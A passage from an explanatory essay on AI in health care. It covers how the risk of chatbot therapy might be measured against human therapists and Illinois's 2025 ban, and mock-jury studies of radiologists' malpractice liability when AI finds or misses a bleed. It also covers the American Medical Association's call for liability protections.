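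The section doesn't explain how to measure that risk, including which harms count, whether to count them per conversation or per course of treatment, and whether the therapist's patients must be as ill as the chatbot's users. Suppose a company took the 5.2% rate of lasting bad effects from the larger English and Welsh survey as its baseline. To show that its rate was no more than one percentage point higher, it would need to survey about 6,000 users and 6,000 comparable patients, assuming the true rates were equal and it wanted an 80% chance of success. A large company could do that after release, but tests before release can't measure lasting effects on the public.

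Illinois instead banned AI therapy in August 2025. Its law reserves therapy for licensed professionals, so a chatbot can't qualify even if it fails less often than they do. This avoids having to measure risk, but it also rules out AI therapy for people who can't get a therapist, however safe chatbots become. Utah's comparison with therapists has a similar weakness, because a chatbot could be riskier than a therapist and still be much better than no care.

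### When AI becomes the standard for doctors

Courts may also start to judge human professionals by what an AI would have done. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI:

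| What participants were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often the scans it clears are abnormal | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the differences came from what people knew about the AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people tend to think AI gets everything right. Lenskjold and colleagues thought nearly the opposite, distrust of AI, might explain their survey results. In both situations, people could judge more fairly if they knew how often the AI is wrong.

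Juries also see a biased sample of the disagreements between radiologists and AI. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 18 of these along with 49 healthy scans. Almost three-quarters of its 67 flags are false alarms, and a radiologist is right to dismiss them. But a healthy patient has no reason to sue, so jurors see only the cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong.

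Radiologists may be able to reduce their risk by changing how they work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. But reading every scan twice takes time, which reduces one of the main benefits of using AI.

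These were hypothetical cases, and Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist. But doctors are already worried about liability. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would protect doctors when properly used AI products harm patients and would require AI companies to carry insurance. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that American law generally holds the physician responsible for negligence even when AI is involved, while the developer's liability is limited.

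If doctors order more tests whenever an AI raises an alarm, they may miss less disease, but more healthy patients will have unnecessary scans. They may also stop correcting the AI when it is wrong. Researchers who then compared AI with doctors would find fewer differences, partly because the doctors had been following the AI.
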